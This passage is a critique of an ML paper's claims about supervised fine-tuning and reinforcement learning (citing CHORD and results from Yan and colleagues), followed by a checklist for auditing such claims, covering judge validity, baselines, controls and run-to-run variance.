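The RCPA paper cites another study, CHORD, for the claim that SFT damages a model and that reinforcement learning after SFT often does worse than reinforcement learning alone. The results from Yan and colleagues fit the claim about damage but not the one about reinforcement learning. On all three of their datasets, SFT followed by GRPO did far better on the task than GRPO alone.

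### Checks for a claim of this kind

1. Count how often the untrained model passes, with the same judge and threshold as in training.
2. Give the judge correct answers written by other people. If it rejects many of them, fix the judge first.
3. Look for a measure of correctness on new images, such as an expert's error count, and compare it with a fixed text that ignores the image.
4. Check whether the SFT baseline had several learning rates to choose from, and whether the choice took forgetting into account.
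5. Look for a control that applies ordinary SFT to the all-fail prompts, with the same KL penalty and learning rate.
6. Ask how often injection happened, and whether it stopped as the model improved.
7. Compare the reported gains with the spread between repeated runs, or with a run that had no training signal.
8. Read some of the answers behind any score that is worse than guessing.
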